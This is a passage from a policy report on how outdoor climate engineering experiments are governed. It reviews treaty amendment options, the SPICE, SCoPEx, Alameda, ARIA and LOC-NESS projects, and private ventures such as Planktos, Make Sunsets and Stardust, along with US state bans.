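- **Wait until the 2013 amendment is in force, then add the techniques.** The United Kingdom favoured this, and China supported it in principle. On the present pace it postpones the question until about 2035.
- **Add the techniques to the 2013 amendment now.** The Netherlands saw no legal difficulty. The British delegation replied that amending an amendment not yet in force would confuse governments and might discourage further acceptances, and Sweden wanted all effort to go into bringing the existing text into force.
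- **Adopt a new amendment with a longer list to replace the old one.** Finland objected that the states which had already accepted would have to revise their approvals. The count would in effect start again.

The parties chose none of these options. Waiting is the legally simplest course, but it leaves the fastest-growing techniques outside the binding rule for another decade. Replacing the amendment might attract governments that see no point in ratifying a rule about iron, and only nine acceptances would be lost. But replacement makes sense only if a longer list of techniques would win over more states than it deterred, and the 2024 debate gives little reason to expect that.

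Germany told that meeting the low rate of acceptance was a weakness of the treaty, and the parties set up a group under Chile and Germany to look for remedies. A year later, by Dixon's account, marine geoengineering took up more of the meeting than any other subject. Many delegations were worried about private projects intended to sell carbon credits, some of which were operating without permits or publishing their data. In its October 2025 statement, IMO reported that the parties had drawn up a work plan to increase ratifications of both the Protocol and the amendment, but it did not set a target or a date.

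The legal group's tasks for the October 2026 report included drafting another resolution on how the treaties apply to marine geoengineering and setting out options for listing each technique separately. Separate listing could allow a simple entry for one technique to go ahead while the argument over clouds continued. The group was also to examine how the London rules fit with the new high seas agreement, whose parties have their own environmental assessment duties. A resolution can settle some of these questions, but Article 6bis can enter into force only if 28 more governments deposit their acceptances.

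## Approving and cancelling a single field experiment

No experiment has yet had to satisfy the 2013 amendment. Funders, universities, launch companies and city councils have decided which outdoor tests of climate engineering go ahead, usually case by case, under rules they wrote for each test. Between 2011 and 2024, three solar geoengineering projects had equipment and a site, but all three stopped early. None would have released enough material to change the weather in a neighbouring town. Two later programmes, one British and one American, had their tests formally reviewed beforehand and have fared better.

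### SPICE: two bathtubs of water

Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a £1.6 million British project led by the University of Bristol. Its engineers were studying whether a giant helium balloon could hold up a 20-kilometre hose, through which pumps on the ground would push reflective particles into the stratosphere. In October 2011 they planned to fly a one-kilometre-high version over a disused airfield at Sculthorpe in Norfolk. It would have sprayed 150 litres of pure water, but the team mainly wanted to record how the balloon and hose moved in different winds, so that it could improve its computer models of the full-size system.

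The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held back the money for the balloon until the project passed a "stage gate". Companies use stage gates in product development to make a team satisfy a panel before it spends money on the next phase. EPSRC added this one after choosing the project. Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016), in *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, interviewed people on all sides of the review. A participant in the funding workshop that produced SPICE told them that wider ethical scrutiny came up "right at the final hurdle".

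The panel met the team on 15 June 2011. Its members were two sociologists, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and Duncan McLaren, who had run Friends of the Earth Scotland and would later sign the non-use call. They applied five criteria:

1. The team has identified the risks and can keep them acceptable.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team has a plan for explaining the project and its purpose clearly.
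4. The team has described possible applications and their effects, and will keep that description under review.
5. The team has ways of finding out what the public and interested groups think.

The panel decided that the team had met the first two criteria and had more to do on the other three. Its verdict was "pass pending", which people read in two ways. One panel member told Murphy and colleagues that the panel had agreed that failing any one criterion meant failing the review, which put pressure on members to choose the softer label. That member understood the verdict to mean that SPICE would pass if its further work proved adequate. Matthew Watson, the project's leader, wrote on his blog the next day that SPICE had passed, pending some further effort. In September the universities announced that the test would take place within months, although the panel had not met again and never did.

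Campaigners wrote to the energy and climate secretary, Chris Huhne, on 26 September. The *SPICE Opposition Letter* (2011) objected that the test's only purpose was to develop hardware for later use, and that it was improper for Britain to fund it while chairing talks on geoengineering under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). It did not claim that the water would hurt anyone. It accepted that the CBD's 2010 text allows small experiments, but argued that a kilometre-high hose is not a "controlled setting" and that testing equipment is not the same as gathering scientific data. The government replied that SPICE did not violate the CBD and that funding decisions belonged to the research councils, according to Geoengineering Politics' *UK Government Rejects Call to Suspend SPICE* (2011).

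EPSRC postponed the test on 29 September, three days after the letter. Watson denied on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), that the campaign had caused the delay. He wrote that the decision came before the letter arrived and was meant to give the team time for wider consultation. His account is plausible, because the panel had asked for that consultation in June and the team had not finished it.

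A conflict of interest came to light during the delay. Before anyone proposed the project, Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop behind SPICE, had applied for a patent on a balloon system for spreading particles. The application also named two Cambridge engineers, Chris Burgoyne and Hugh Hunt, who was running the balloon test. All the SPICE partners had promised not to profit from the results. Watson said that most of the team learned the details only a year into the project, while The Conversation reported that the funders had known before they awarded the grant. Both accounts may be correct, in which case the funders could have resolved the conflict at the start, but most of the team, whose reputations depended on resolving it, did not know the details.

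Watson announced the cancellation in May 2012. In a personal statement, preserved in a mailing-list thread started by Carana (2012), *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*, he cited the lack of any international agreement on governing such tests, the patent, and time. The balloon data would lose value as the modelling work neared its end, so another postponement would have amounted to cancellation. Hunt was blunter in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, saying that EPSRC had never given the go-ahead and that "we've had enough of waiting".

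Stephen Salter, an Edinburgh engineer, thought the decision made no sense. He pointed out on the same mailing list that a patent does not stop other people doing research, and that the team could have pumped water up the hose without releasing any. He was right about the engineering, but this change would not have satisfied critics who objected to the hose itself.

### SCoPEx: a flight that would have released nothing

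The Harvard project SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was designed to study how particles behave in the stratosphere, a question SPICE had left aside. A balloon would have lifted an instrument package to about 20 kilometres and released between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of mineral dust, probably chalk. Propellers would have let the package turn round and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread, whether they clumped and how they changed the chemistry of the surrounding air. *An Update on SCoPEx*, a statement by the Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock, names David Keith and Frank Keutsch as the professors who initiated the project. Keith is also the second author of Parson and Keith.

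Harvard set up an outside advisory committee in 2019, several years after the design work began. According to DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*, the university asked it to judge the experiment's scientific quality and importance, its risks, how well the team managed them, and what consultation the experiment needed. The committee could only advise. Under the terms in the Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance*, the researchers promised to answer its questions publicly before starting any field experiment, but Harvard and the team kept the power to alter, delay or cancel one.

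The first flight was planned for June 2021 from Esrange, a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden. It would have carried no particles. According to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), the team only wanted to check that the platform worked, so that a later flight could carry the equipment to release particles. The Swedish Space Corporation, which runs Esrange, had been launching balloons there since 1974. The Keutsch Group expected the move to bring Swedish and German scientists into the project.

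The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the region, wrote to the committee in February 2021 together with three Swedish environmental groups. They objected that nobody had consulted the Saami, that the committee was almost entirely American, and that solar geoengineering was too dangerous to develop and would distract from cutting emissions. Only the first two objections were specific to this flight. Shuchi Talati, who sat on the committee, has since explained that it was almost entirely American because Harvard set it up for an experiment inside the United States.

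The space corporation cancelled the flight at the end of March. It had consulted geoengineering experts, other interested parties and the Harvard committee, and decided in agreement with the committee, according to a report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The committee recommended suspending all test flights until it could make a final recommendation after public consultation in Sweden that included Indigenous people. Neither body relied on a treaty or resolution about climate engineering. Sweden is a party to the CBD and the London Protocol, but the Protocol does not cover a balloon over land, and a flight that released nothing could not have affected biodiversity.

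SCoPEx never flew. Its researchers decided to suspend it in the second half of 2023, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024. According to Scientific American, Keutsch told reporters that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment* (Harvey, 2024) attributes the cancellation to years of opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The two explanations are compatible, since waiting three years for permission to test an empty gondola would give a scientist good reason to work on something else. Keutsch kept the instrument for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering.

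The committee published its framework when it closed. In its closing statement, which Andrew Lockley (2024) forwarded to the mailing list as *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, it asked Harvard to set clear criteria and decision points for any future launch, consult the communities around the launch site first, and restore some form of oversight if the university resumed solar geoengineering experiments.

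Committee members spoke more frankly about their work elsewhere. In Talati's view, the committee came "a bit too late", when the experiment was already under way, and the team did not apply all of its guidance. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (*Science*, August 2024), the members recommended setting standard or central rules before a project starts. Sikina Jinnah, another member, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that consultation should change as a project develops. Early on, researchers introduce the idea and collect reactions. As an outdoor test approaches, people near the site should help shape the test.

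By the time the Saami Council heard about the SCoPEx flight planned near Kiruna, the team had chosen the site, the contractor and the month, so the only thing left to discuss was whether to cancel.

### Alameda: a sprayer on an aircraft carrier

The University of Washington's test in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay, began on 2 April 2024, when its researchers started spraying tiny sea-salt particles across the flight deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They wanted to see how the plume from their nozzle developed as it moved through outdoor air, which they needed to know before anyone could use such a device on clouds. The spray was far too weak to brighten clouds. It was the first outdoor test of such a device in the United States, according to a news report on the University of Washington's site.

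The researchers had the museum's agreement but had not told the city, which owns the pier. The city learned of the spraying after it had started and told the researchers to stop on 4 May. Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reported that the tests breached the city's lease with the museum. The city could therefore act as a landlord, without needing a law on geoengineering, air quality or research.

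City officials then had the spray evaluated. They had already stated, in the City of Alameda's *City responds to questions*, that they saw no indication that the earlier spraying threatened health or the environment, and their experts later found little or no risk. The five council members still voted unanimously on the night of 4 June to reject the project. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) gives their reasons: nobody had notified the city or the public, the researchers had not approached the regional air and water regulators, the council wanted more analysis of health effects, and the tests took place close to the public, especially young people.

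In *City of Alameda puts a stop*, the campaigners Hughes and Rangani (2024) presented the vote as a community refusing consent to a geoengineering experiment, not only as a dispute over a lease. The council did not mention international law.

Most of the council's complaints were about procedure, and the researchers could have dealt with those before April with a notice, a call to the regulators and a short health study, which would have cost little. They might still have lost the vote, since a council has little reason to accept even a tiny risk near a crowded museum for a benefit that would go to the whole world. But they would have been asking permission before the test instead of after it had started. E&E News reported in 2025 that the programme had meanwhile discussed a much larger spraying test over several thousand square miles of ocean, which Alameda's council had not heard about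 when it voted.

### ARIA: tests with a committee in place first

Britain returned to outdoor experiments through a different funder. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, is paying for five of them in its climate cooling programme:

- one pumps seawater onto Arctic sea ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice;
- two spray seawater to study its effect on how much light clouds reflect;
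- one uses electric charge for the same purpose;
- one carries milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere to see how they age, and brings all of it back to the ground.

ARIA limits every test in time and size, and requires its effects to fade within a day. The dust experiment addresses some of the same questions as SCoPEx without releasing anything. But dust in a container cannot show how a plume spreads or whether it clumps in the open air, so the main question SCoPEx was meant to answer is still open.

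ARIA set up an independent oversight committee in late 2024, months before it announced which projects it would fund. Talati joined it, bringing the Harvard experience with her. She explained in *A Note on Joining the Oversight Committee for ARIA Program* (Talati, 2024) that the programme was meant to set rules before running experiments. Before each test, the researchers consult people near the site, complete an environmental assessment, and then send the committee their plans, including a record of the consultation. The committee advises, and ARIA's chief executive decides. ARIA can overrule the committee, but the committee may say publicly that it was overruled.

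The sea-ice project was the first to pass review. On 9 December 2025 the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval on two conditions. ARIA had to confirm that the researchers had followed every relevant law and permit, including Indigenous rights under the 2007 UN declaration, and the teams had to keep consulting local communities. ARIA's chief executive replied nine days later, and the project scheduled its tests for January to summer 2026. SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments* describes two small precautions in the design, a strainer on the pump to keep fish out and a rule that the sea must be at least ten metres deep.

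By early 2026 this was the only one of the five experiments with finished assessments, according to ARIA's answer to a request for information. In April ARIA (2026) was still describing the process that the next experiments would have to pass, and called the programme early-stage. So only one experiment has been approved so far, and it is the one least connected with reflecting sunlight from the sky. The committee has not yet had to rule on a cloud-spraying test that people living nearby strongly oppose.

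ARIA also shares a weakness with the German ministry that approved the LOHAFEX iron experiment in 2009, because ARIA both funds the research and makes the final decision on it. The committee's first condition even left ARIA to confirm that its own projects were legal. Publishing the letters helps, since anyone can compare the advice with the decision, but the decision is still made by a body with a stake in the programme.

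### LOC-NESS: a permit under dumping law

The fifth case concerns the ocean rather than sunlight. In August 2025, researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts tested alkalinity enhancement, in which an alkaline substance lets seawater hold more carbon dioxide and so draw more from the air. Their project, LOC-NESS, released about 65,000 litres of sodium hydroxide (caustic lye) solution from a ship in the Gulf of Maine, along with a red dye to track the patch. Sodium hydroxide was by far the most chemically active material released in the five projects described here.

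The team needed a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the ocean dumping statute that implements the London Convention. When the EPA published a draft permit for comment, Friends of the Earth and some fishermen objected that the lye could kill plankton, fish eggs and larvae, and that the project would open the way to commercial dumping. The agency granted a research permit that capped the volume and required monitoring. The team had first planned a smaller release near Martha's Vineyard for 2024, but postponed it because no suitable ship was available. Its first results, presented in early 2026, showed that the water had taken up as much as ten tonnes of carbon within days, and showed no significant harm to plankton or to fish and lobster larvae.

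LOC-NESS had the clearest rules of the five. The EPA did not fund the work, and a statute specified what it had to consider and required it to answer the application. Objectors knew where to send their objections and that someone had to read them. LOC-NESS was also the only one for which a treaty determined whose approval was needed. That treaty was the 1972 London Convention, not the newer amendment or the CBD's guidance. The permit did not depend on satisfying opponents, and some remained dissatisfied.

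### The steps that recur

| Project | When outside review began | When people near the site could respond | Who could say yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | After EPSRC had funded the project | Workshops before the review, interest groups mostly after it | EPSRC, which set no deadline |
| SCoPEx | Years into the design | After the team had booked the flight | Harvard on paper, the launch company in practice |
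| Alameda | After spraying started | After spraying started | The museum, then the city as its landlord |
| ARIA sea ice | Before ARIA announced its projects | Before approval | ARIA's chief executive |
| LOC-NESS | With the permit application | Before the permit | The EPA |

The timing of review and consultation explains which projects went ahead better than the amount released does. LOC-NESS put tonnes of lye in the sea and finished, while SCoPEx could not launch an empty platform. Critics could ask for changes if review and consultation came before the team had fixed its site and date, but otherwise they could only ask for cancellation. Five cases are too few to prove this, and the successful projects also had a less provocative aim, as neither was meant to put particles in the stratosphere.

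An independent review is of little use if it has no clear end. The verdict "pass pending" let the SPICE team announce a test that the panel had not cleared. A panel could avoid this by approving the test, refusing it, or listing the changes it wants in writing and setting a date to review them. The date matters to researchers as well as the panel. SPICE's team gave up partly because the funder's decision never came, so the experiment ended without anyone having decided against it.

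Researchers have to disclose their interests to the public, not only to the funder. The SPICE patent did damage mainly because it came to light late, in a project that had promised to seek no profit. A standard declaration of patents, shareholdings and donors, published with the first announcement, would have let critics raise the issue while it could still be fixed, for instance by Davidson assigning the patent to a public body. Watson's team was already trying to explain that the patent was meant to be protective, not commercial, but by then this sounded like an excuse.

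The procedure also needs to name who decides. In three of the five cases, a party outside the review stopped the test: a launch contractor, a landlord, and a research council that did not answer. No procedure can remove the veto of a party that controls something the experiment needs, but it can involve that party early. If the Harvard committee had asked the Swedish Space Corporation in 2020 what would make it withdraw, the team would have learned of the problem before it had a launch date.

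### The charge that symbolism stopped harmless tests

Researchers complain that these tests posed no danger and were stopped by symbolic objections. Watson wrote that it was hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment than his. The complaint fits SPICE and SCoPEx much better than Alameda, where the council was doing its ordinary job by asking for notice and a health study. According to Gupta (2025), the evidence review for the European Commission's scientific advisers found more widely that actual decisions on outdoor experiments have considered far more than physical harm.

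Opponents agree that the tests were harmless but say this was never the issue. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, by Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013), presents their case most clearly, and two of the three worked on SPICE. The paper draws on 29 interviews, mostly with campaigners and scientists, and a workshop for 15 people. Nearly everyone agreed that the balloon posed no direct environmental risk but was still worth debating. One interviewee saw no risk in the trial itself, only in the reason for holding it. Because geoengineering is defined by its purpose, objecting to the purpose means objecting to geoengineering itself.

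If that is right, a size threshold cannot settle the matter. In 2013, Parson and Keith proposed banning experiments large enough to have a discernible effect on the environment and letting scientists work freely below a separate, lower limit. Stilgoe and colleagues replied that people will dispute where the line belongs, and that a team working below it will still face public questions about the purpose of its work.

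The other reply accepts the complaint and concludes that the objectors should not have prevailed. Parson and Keith argue that demands for elaborate governance before any research can become a ban by another name. If objectors insist that a body representing the whole world approve the work, it never starts, because no such body exists. Parson and Keith would let research and its rules develop together, with rule-makers learning from each small test. Keith had a stake in the argument as one of SCoPEx's founders, but SPICE supports him on one point, since Watson gave the lack of international agreements as a reason for cancelling a test that no agreement forbade.

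For the stage gate, Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, brought together 32 members of the public in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham for a day and a half each. Almost all were willing to let the balloon fly if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with putting aerosols in the stratosphere. They judged the test separately from the technology, which the campaigners said nobody could do. They also wanted international rules to be under development before the work went further. This is limited evidence of what the public would have accepted, because the sample was small and came from one country.

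Opponents of a field experiment can fairly question its purpose, but the researchers are right that a dispute over one test at a village airfield or a city pier is a poor place to decide whether a country should be developing solar geoengineering at all. A funder can ask that question once, in public, before it opens a programme. British funders have recently answered it differently. ARIA funds outdoor tests, while NERC (2026), the environmental research council, announced a public dialogue alongside a set of projects that will use only computer models and historical data.

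Another drawback of judging experiments only by their stated aim is that the most candid teams get the hardest treatment. Stilgoe and colleagues mention E-PEACE, an outdoor cloud experiment from about the same time as SPICE. Its results were clearly useful for geoengineering, but its scientists did not describe it as geoengineering research, and it drew far less attention than SPICE. A rule would be harder to sidestep if it required notice of any deliberate release of more than a small amount of particles into clouds or the stratosphere, whatever the scientists call it, and left the argument about purpose to the programme's funders.

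## Dealing with actors who ignore the rules

The SPICE and SCoPEx teams needed the support of a funder and a university, and they gave up when they did not get permission. A company with private money and its own ship or balloons can go ahead without asking anyone. Treaties and conference decisions on climate engineering cannot stop it directly, because they address states. To stop it, a state with jurisdiction over the company must have a domestic law that applies and be willing to enforce it.

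A state can gain legal power over a climate engineering project in several ways. The country where a ship is registered, called the flag state, can regulate it anywhere at sea. Any country can refuse a ship entry to its ports, and the London treaties also require parties to apply the dumping rules to ships that load cargo in their territory. A government controls what people do on its land and in its airspace. It can also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, though few environmental laws apply there. An ocean project needs a ship, a port and a cargo, which gives several states a chance to intervene. Fewer states can intervene in a balloon launch, which needs only a field.

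### Planktos and the closed port

Russ George, a San Francisco businessman, turned a small research group into Planktos Corporation early in 2007 and put its shares on the market. According to Popular Science's *Carbon Discredit* (2008), the company was selling carbon credits at $5 a ton before it had put any iron in the sea. It planned six voyages, the first to a patch of the Pacific, west of the Galápagos, more than twice the size of Rhode Island.

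The EPA told Planktos that it might need a permit under the American ocean dumping law, which covers ships registered in the United States even on the high seas. The company answered that it would use a ship under a foreign flag. Changing a ship's flag takes little more than paperwork, so the warning did not end the project.

Publicity had more effect on Planktos. In May 2007 Greenpeace, the Ecuadorian group Acción Ecológica and others accused the company of gambling with the Galápagos, and Ecuador's government also raised concerns. Sea Shepherd, whose crews had rammed and sunk nine ships since 1979, threatened to confront the Planktos ship. Planktos gave up the Pacific site, and its ship left Florida in November for an undisclosed destination.

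The ship was heading for the Canary Islands, where it planned to load 100 tons of iron and, according to George, pick up a team of local scientists. Spanish officials radioed it 18 miles out and forbade it to enter, so Planktos got neither the iron nor the scientists. Spain did not need a climate engineering rule to do this. The London parties had declared large-scale fertilisation unjustified a month earlier, but Courtland (2008), in *Planktos dead in the water*, noted that their statement had no legal force against the company.

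Planktos was running out of money while its ship waited in Madeira. Its shares had fallen from $2.56 in early summer to a few cents by mid-December. In February Planktos (2008) postponed the project indefinitely and blamed "anti-offset crusaders" for its trouble raising capital. Investors also had commercial reasons to leave, since a research ship cost at least $25,000 a day and only three of the dozen earlier iron experiments had shown conclusively that the carbon stayed out of the air for any considerable time.

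A rival company, Climos, promised to obtain permits, assess the environmental impact and sell no credits until scientists had proved the method. It raised $3.5 million, but Ken Buesseler, an oceanographer who had helped lead several iron experiments, thought that answering the main questions would cost $50 million to $100 million. Climos never ran its cruise. A firm that follows the rules has nothing to sell for years, and few investors will wait that long.

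### Haida Gwaii and the investigation afterwards

George returned in 2012 with a different source of money. Old Massett, a Haida village on the islands of Haida Gwaii in western Canada, lent about 2.5 million Canadian dollars to the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, which made George its chief scientist. In July a chartered fishing boat spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate a few hundred kilometres offshore. Villagers hoped the iron would feed plankton, the plankton would feed young salmon, and carbon credits would repay the loan.

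The pressures that had stopped Planktos did not apply to this company, which had no share price to collapse and did not need a foreign port. Few people outside the project knew about the release until October, when *The Guardian* reported it during the CBD's conference in Hyderabad, too late for campaigners to prevent it.

Canada had almost every legal basis a state can have for acting against the company. The company was Canadian, and Canada belongs to the CBD and both London treaties. The Canadian Environmental Protection Act of 1999 forbids disposal at sea without a permit, including from Canadian ships on the high seas. Federal officers opened an investigation and searched the company's offices in March 2013. The company challenged the search warrants in court.

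The Act's definition of "disposal" made prosecution difficult. Like the London treaties, the Act exempts matter placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, unless this is contrary to the treaties' aims. Prosecutors would therefore have had to persuade a judge that feeding salmon was contrary to those aims. Their best authority was the 2008 London resolution, which is not legally binding. The 2013 amendment would remove the need for that argument, but Canada has not accepted it. The government has never announced charges.

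### Make Sunsets and the border

Make Sunsets needs far less equipment. In 2022 its co-founder Luke Iseman released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. The company now sells "cooling credits", each for one gram of sulphur dioxide. It claims that each gram will offset a year of warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It complained that nobody had notified it or sought its consent, and cited the CBD's 2010 text, which governments have rarely used against a company. EPA (2025) later described Make Sunsets as "already banned in Mexico", although the ministry had published only a statement of intent. The company moved its launches to Nevada.

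American law gave officials few powers over Make Sunsets. A 1972 statute requires anyone who modifies the weather to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the agency cannot refuse permission. In April 2025 the EPA turned to the Clean Air Act. In a letter to the company, Tardif (2025), a senior EPA official, gave it thirty days to answer questions and warned of penalties if it did not. Tardif wrote that the agency was still "evaluating whether Make Sunsets is subject to" the Act.

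The company's website listed more than 124 launches at the time. If each balloon had carried two kilograms, the total would have been about a quarter of a tonne, enough by SRM360's ratio to cool the planet by 25 billionths of a degree. A coal-fired power station can emit thousands of tonnes of the same gas in a year, so a pollution case against the company would have looked strange. According to the law scholars Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, the EPA had still issued no rule on solar geoengineering by mid-2026.

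*What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the company had 13 months of cash left, so it may run out of money before any regulator acts. Consumer protection law would probably fit the case better than air pollution law, because the doubtful part of the business is its claims to customers about what a gram can do.

### Stardust and the rules it wrote for itself

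Stardust Solutions is a different problem, because it has far more money and few rules exist for it to break. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, registered it in Delaware, and run it from outside Tel Aviv. They had raised 75 million dollars by September 2026, according to Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. The company says it has no affiliation with the Israeli government.

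Stardust is developing its own reflective particle and ways to disperse and monitor it. According to Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025), the company aims to patent the particle and sell the technology to governments, which would presumably provide the aircraft and decide whether to deploy it. Stardust also hired the Washington lobbying firm Holland & Knight to seek regulation and possible federal contracts. The law required the lobbying firm to disclose this work, but it did not do so at first. It told Hiar and Mathiesen (2025), in *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*, that this was a clerical error.

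Yanai Yedvab, the chief executive, has pledged not to deploy the technology without approval from governments, according to Just Security. In April 2026 the company published a 14-page paper of safety standards, which Hiar (2026) presented in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* as an attempt to calm concerns about commercial interests. The company also revised its guiding principles.

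People who favour research were among the critics. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Shuchi Talati objected that Stardust had written its own principles and that nobody independent could verify them. Marianna Linz, head of research at Reflective, a non-profit that promotes aerosol research, thought Stardust was already violating them by claiming to be transparent while sharing no specific results. Janos Pasztor, whose 2024 governance report Stardust endorsed, wanted to know how its patents would serve the public interest. Contained outdoor experiments were supposedly due to begin that month, and Yedvab promised to disclose the particle's composition within months. Stardust has since revealed its particles, and one campaigner told SRM360 that private experiments were "moving faster than public science".

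Yedvab's pledge is somewhat credible because Stardust intends to sell to governments and so has little to gain from deploying alone. But "governments" could mean only one, so a contract with the United States would meet the condition even if every other country objected. Israel belongs to the CBD and could apply the 2010 guidance to work on its territory, but the company is registered in the United States, which never joined.

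### Bans by American states

Some American states have acted without waiting for federal or international rules. Hester and Segall count 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both in 38 states since 2023. Three became law, Tennessee's in 2024 and Florida's and Louisiana's in 2025.

The three laws ban nearly the same thing. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2691* (2024) bans putting any substance into the air for the "express purpose" of changing the weather, the temperature or the strength of sunlight. Violators risk criminal fines of up to 10,000 dollars a day and civil penalties of up to 25,000. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) makes the offence a felony, with up to five years in prison and fines of up to 100,000 dollars. It also requires airports to report monthly on any aircraft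 fitted for such releases. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 46* (2025) exempts crop spraying and firefighting below 1,000 feet.

Hester and Segall, who want a permit system instead, warn that many of the proposed bills are worded loosely enough to cover a researcher running a climate model. The enacted laws are narrower because they cover only releases into the air, but they have no general exception for small experiments, which makes them stricter than the CBD's text. Oddly, the words "express purpose" also mean that a scientist who releases two kilograms of chalk to see how the plume spreads could argue that changing the temperature was never the purpose, while Make Sunsets could not because it advertises cooling.

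State bans are most secure against balloons and least secure against aircraft, which a real deployment would use. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Opinion No. 25-06* (2025) concludes that the state can probably enforce its ban against work done from the ground, but that federal aviation law might block enforcement in navigable airspace. Federal law also bars states from setting their own emission standards for aircraft engines. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026) nevertheless extended that state's ban to releases made by burning fuel in an aircraft engine.

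Part of the support for these laws comes from the false belief that ordinary aircraft trails contain chemicals the government is secretly spreading. Florida's ban had no documented violations by mid-2026, and the state had never received an application in 68 years of licensing weather modification. Such laws can close launch sites to future researchers, but a company can move its balloon launches to another state.

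### What stopped projects, and what did not

Planktos stopped because it depended on a port and on investors, and both could refuse. Old Massett's project depended on neither, and Canadian investigators could act only after the release. Permits mostly restrain people who want to stay within the law, such as the Woods Hole team that waited for EPA approval before releasing lye in the Gulf of Maine. Publicity helps only if it comes before a release. If the law had required advance notice of outdoor releases, campaigners and officials could have questioned the Old Massett project before the boat sailed.

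Governments could also forbid the sale of credits from any release that no authority had approved. Planktos, the Haida company and Make Sunsets all counted on selling credits. The ban would not affect Stardust, which plans to sell to governments.

Treaty membership explains little about these cases. Domestic law and officials willing to use it mattered more. Canada belonged to all the treaties and punished nobody. The United States had joined neither the CBD nor the London Protocol, yet it challenged Planktos early and took the matter to the London advisers.

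A home state's absence from a treaty matters most when the company needs nothing from abroad. Under the London treaties, a party can still act against an American company's ship, whatever its flag, if the ship loads its iron in that party's port. No other country has comparable power over a balloon launched from Nevada. Mexico could protest, but it would have no damage on which to base a claim. Other governments could stop their own citizens from investing in the company, insuring it or buying its credits, but this works only if the company needs their money. It would achieve little if the home state became the customer, as Stardust hopes, and other countries would then be dealing with a government's programme.

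## Judging whether the rules restrained research

A rule has restrained climate engineering research only if a team wanted to run an experiment, could have paid for it, and then dropped or changed it because of the rule. Outdoor experiments are rare, and governments have been writing rules about them since 2007, but these facts alone don't show that the rules made them rare.

Several kinds of evidence could show that a rule restrained research. Whoever stopped a project may have cited the rule as the reason. The number of experiments may have held steady until governments adopted the rule and then fallen. Work on a regulated technique may have dwindled while work on a similar, unregulated one continued. None of this would reveal experiments that scientists considered but never proposed. Only a survey could do that, by asking researchers which tests they had given up and why. AI Impacts stresses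 that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, but their opposition does not show whether a rule, a funder or their own judgement kept them from testing it.

### Ten projects and who decided them

In *Taking it outside* (2022), Low, Baum and Sovacool listed 44 climate experiments run or announced since 1990 and studied 21 of them closely. They favoured projects that had caused a public dispute, so their sample probably makes opposition look more common than it was. Eight of the ten projects in the table come from their study. The other two, Alameda and LOC-NESS, happened later.

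| Project | Went ahead? | Who decided | International text invoked | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planktos, iron, 2007 | No | Investors, after Spain closed a port | London statements, and the London Convention through American dumping law | Statements no, Convention yes |
| Izrael, aerosols near the ground, Russia, 2008 | Yes | Russian state scientists | None | – |
| LOHAFEX, iron, 2009 | Yes, after a halt | German research ministry | CBD decision and London resolution of 2008 | No |
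| E-PEACE, particles and clouds, California, 2011 | Yes | The research team | None | – |
| SPICE, balloon and hose, 2011–12 | No | The project leader, after the funder's delay | CBD text of 2010, by campaigners | No |
| Haida Gwaii, iron, 2012 | Yes | The company and the village council | CBD and London texts, after the release | London treaties yes, texts on fertilisation no |
| Great Barrier Reef, cloud brightening, 2020 | Yes | The research team, under Australian law | International guidelines, by campaigners after the test | No |
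| SCoPEx, empty balloon flight, 2021 | No | Swedish Space Corporation | International guidelines and the UN declaration on Indigenous rights, by campaigners | No |
| Alameda, salt spray, 2024 | Stopped after it began | City council | None | – |
| LOC-NESS, alkaline solution, 2025 | Yes | EPA | London Convention, through American law | Yes |

Six of the ten projects went ahead, including four of the seven in which an international text came up. None of the people who ended the four remaining projects gave an international rule as the reason, and SPICE's leader even cited the lack of one.

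Germany's brief halt of LOHAFEX is the clearest case of a government interrupting an experiment because of an international text. LOC-NESS, the only team that applied for approval under a binding treaty, received it.

The first London statement had no more force against other companies than against Planktos. One of these companies planned to release 500 tonnes of dissolved urea in the Sulu Sea, and Geoengineering Monitor's *Convention discourages ocean fertilization* (2007) reported that only the countries responsible for the waters could regulate the release.

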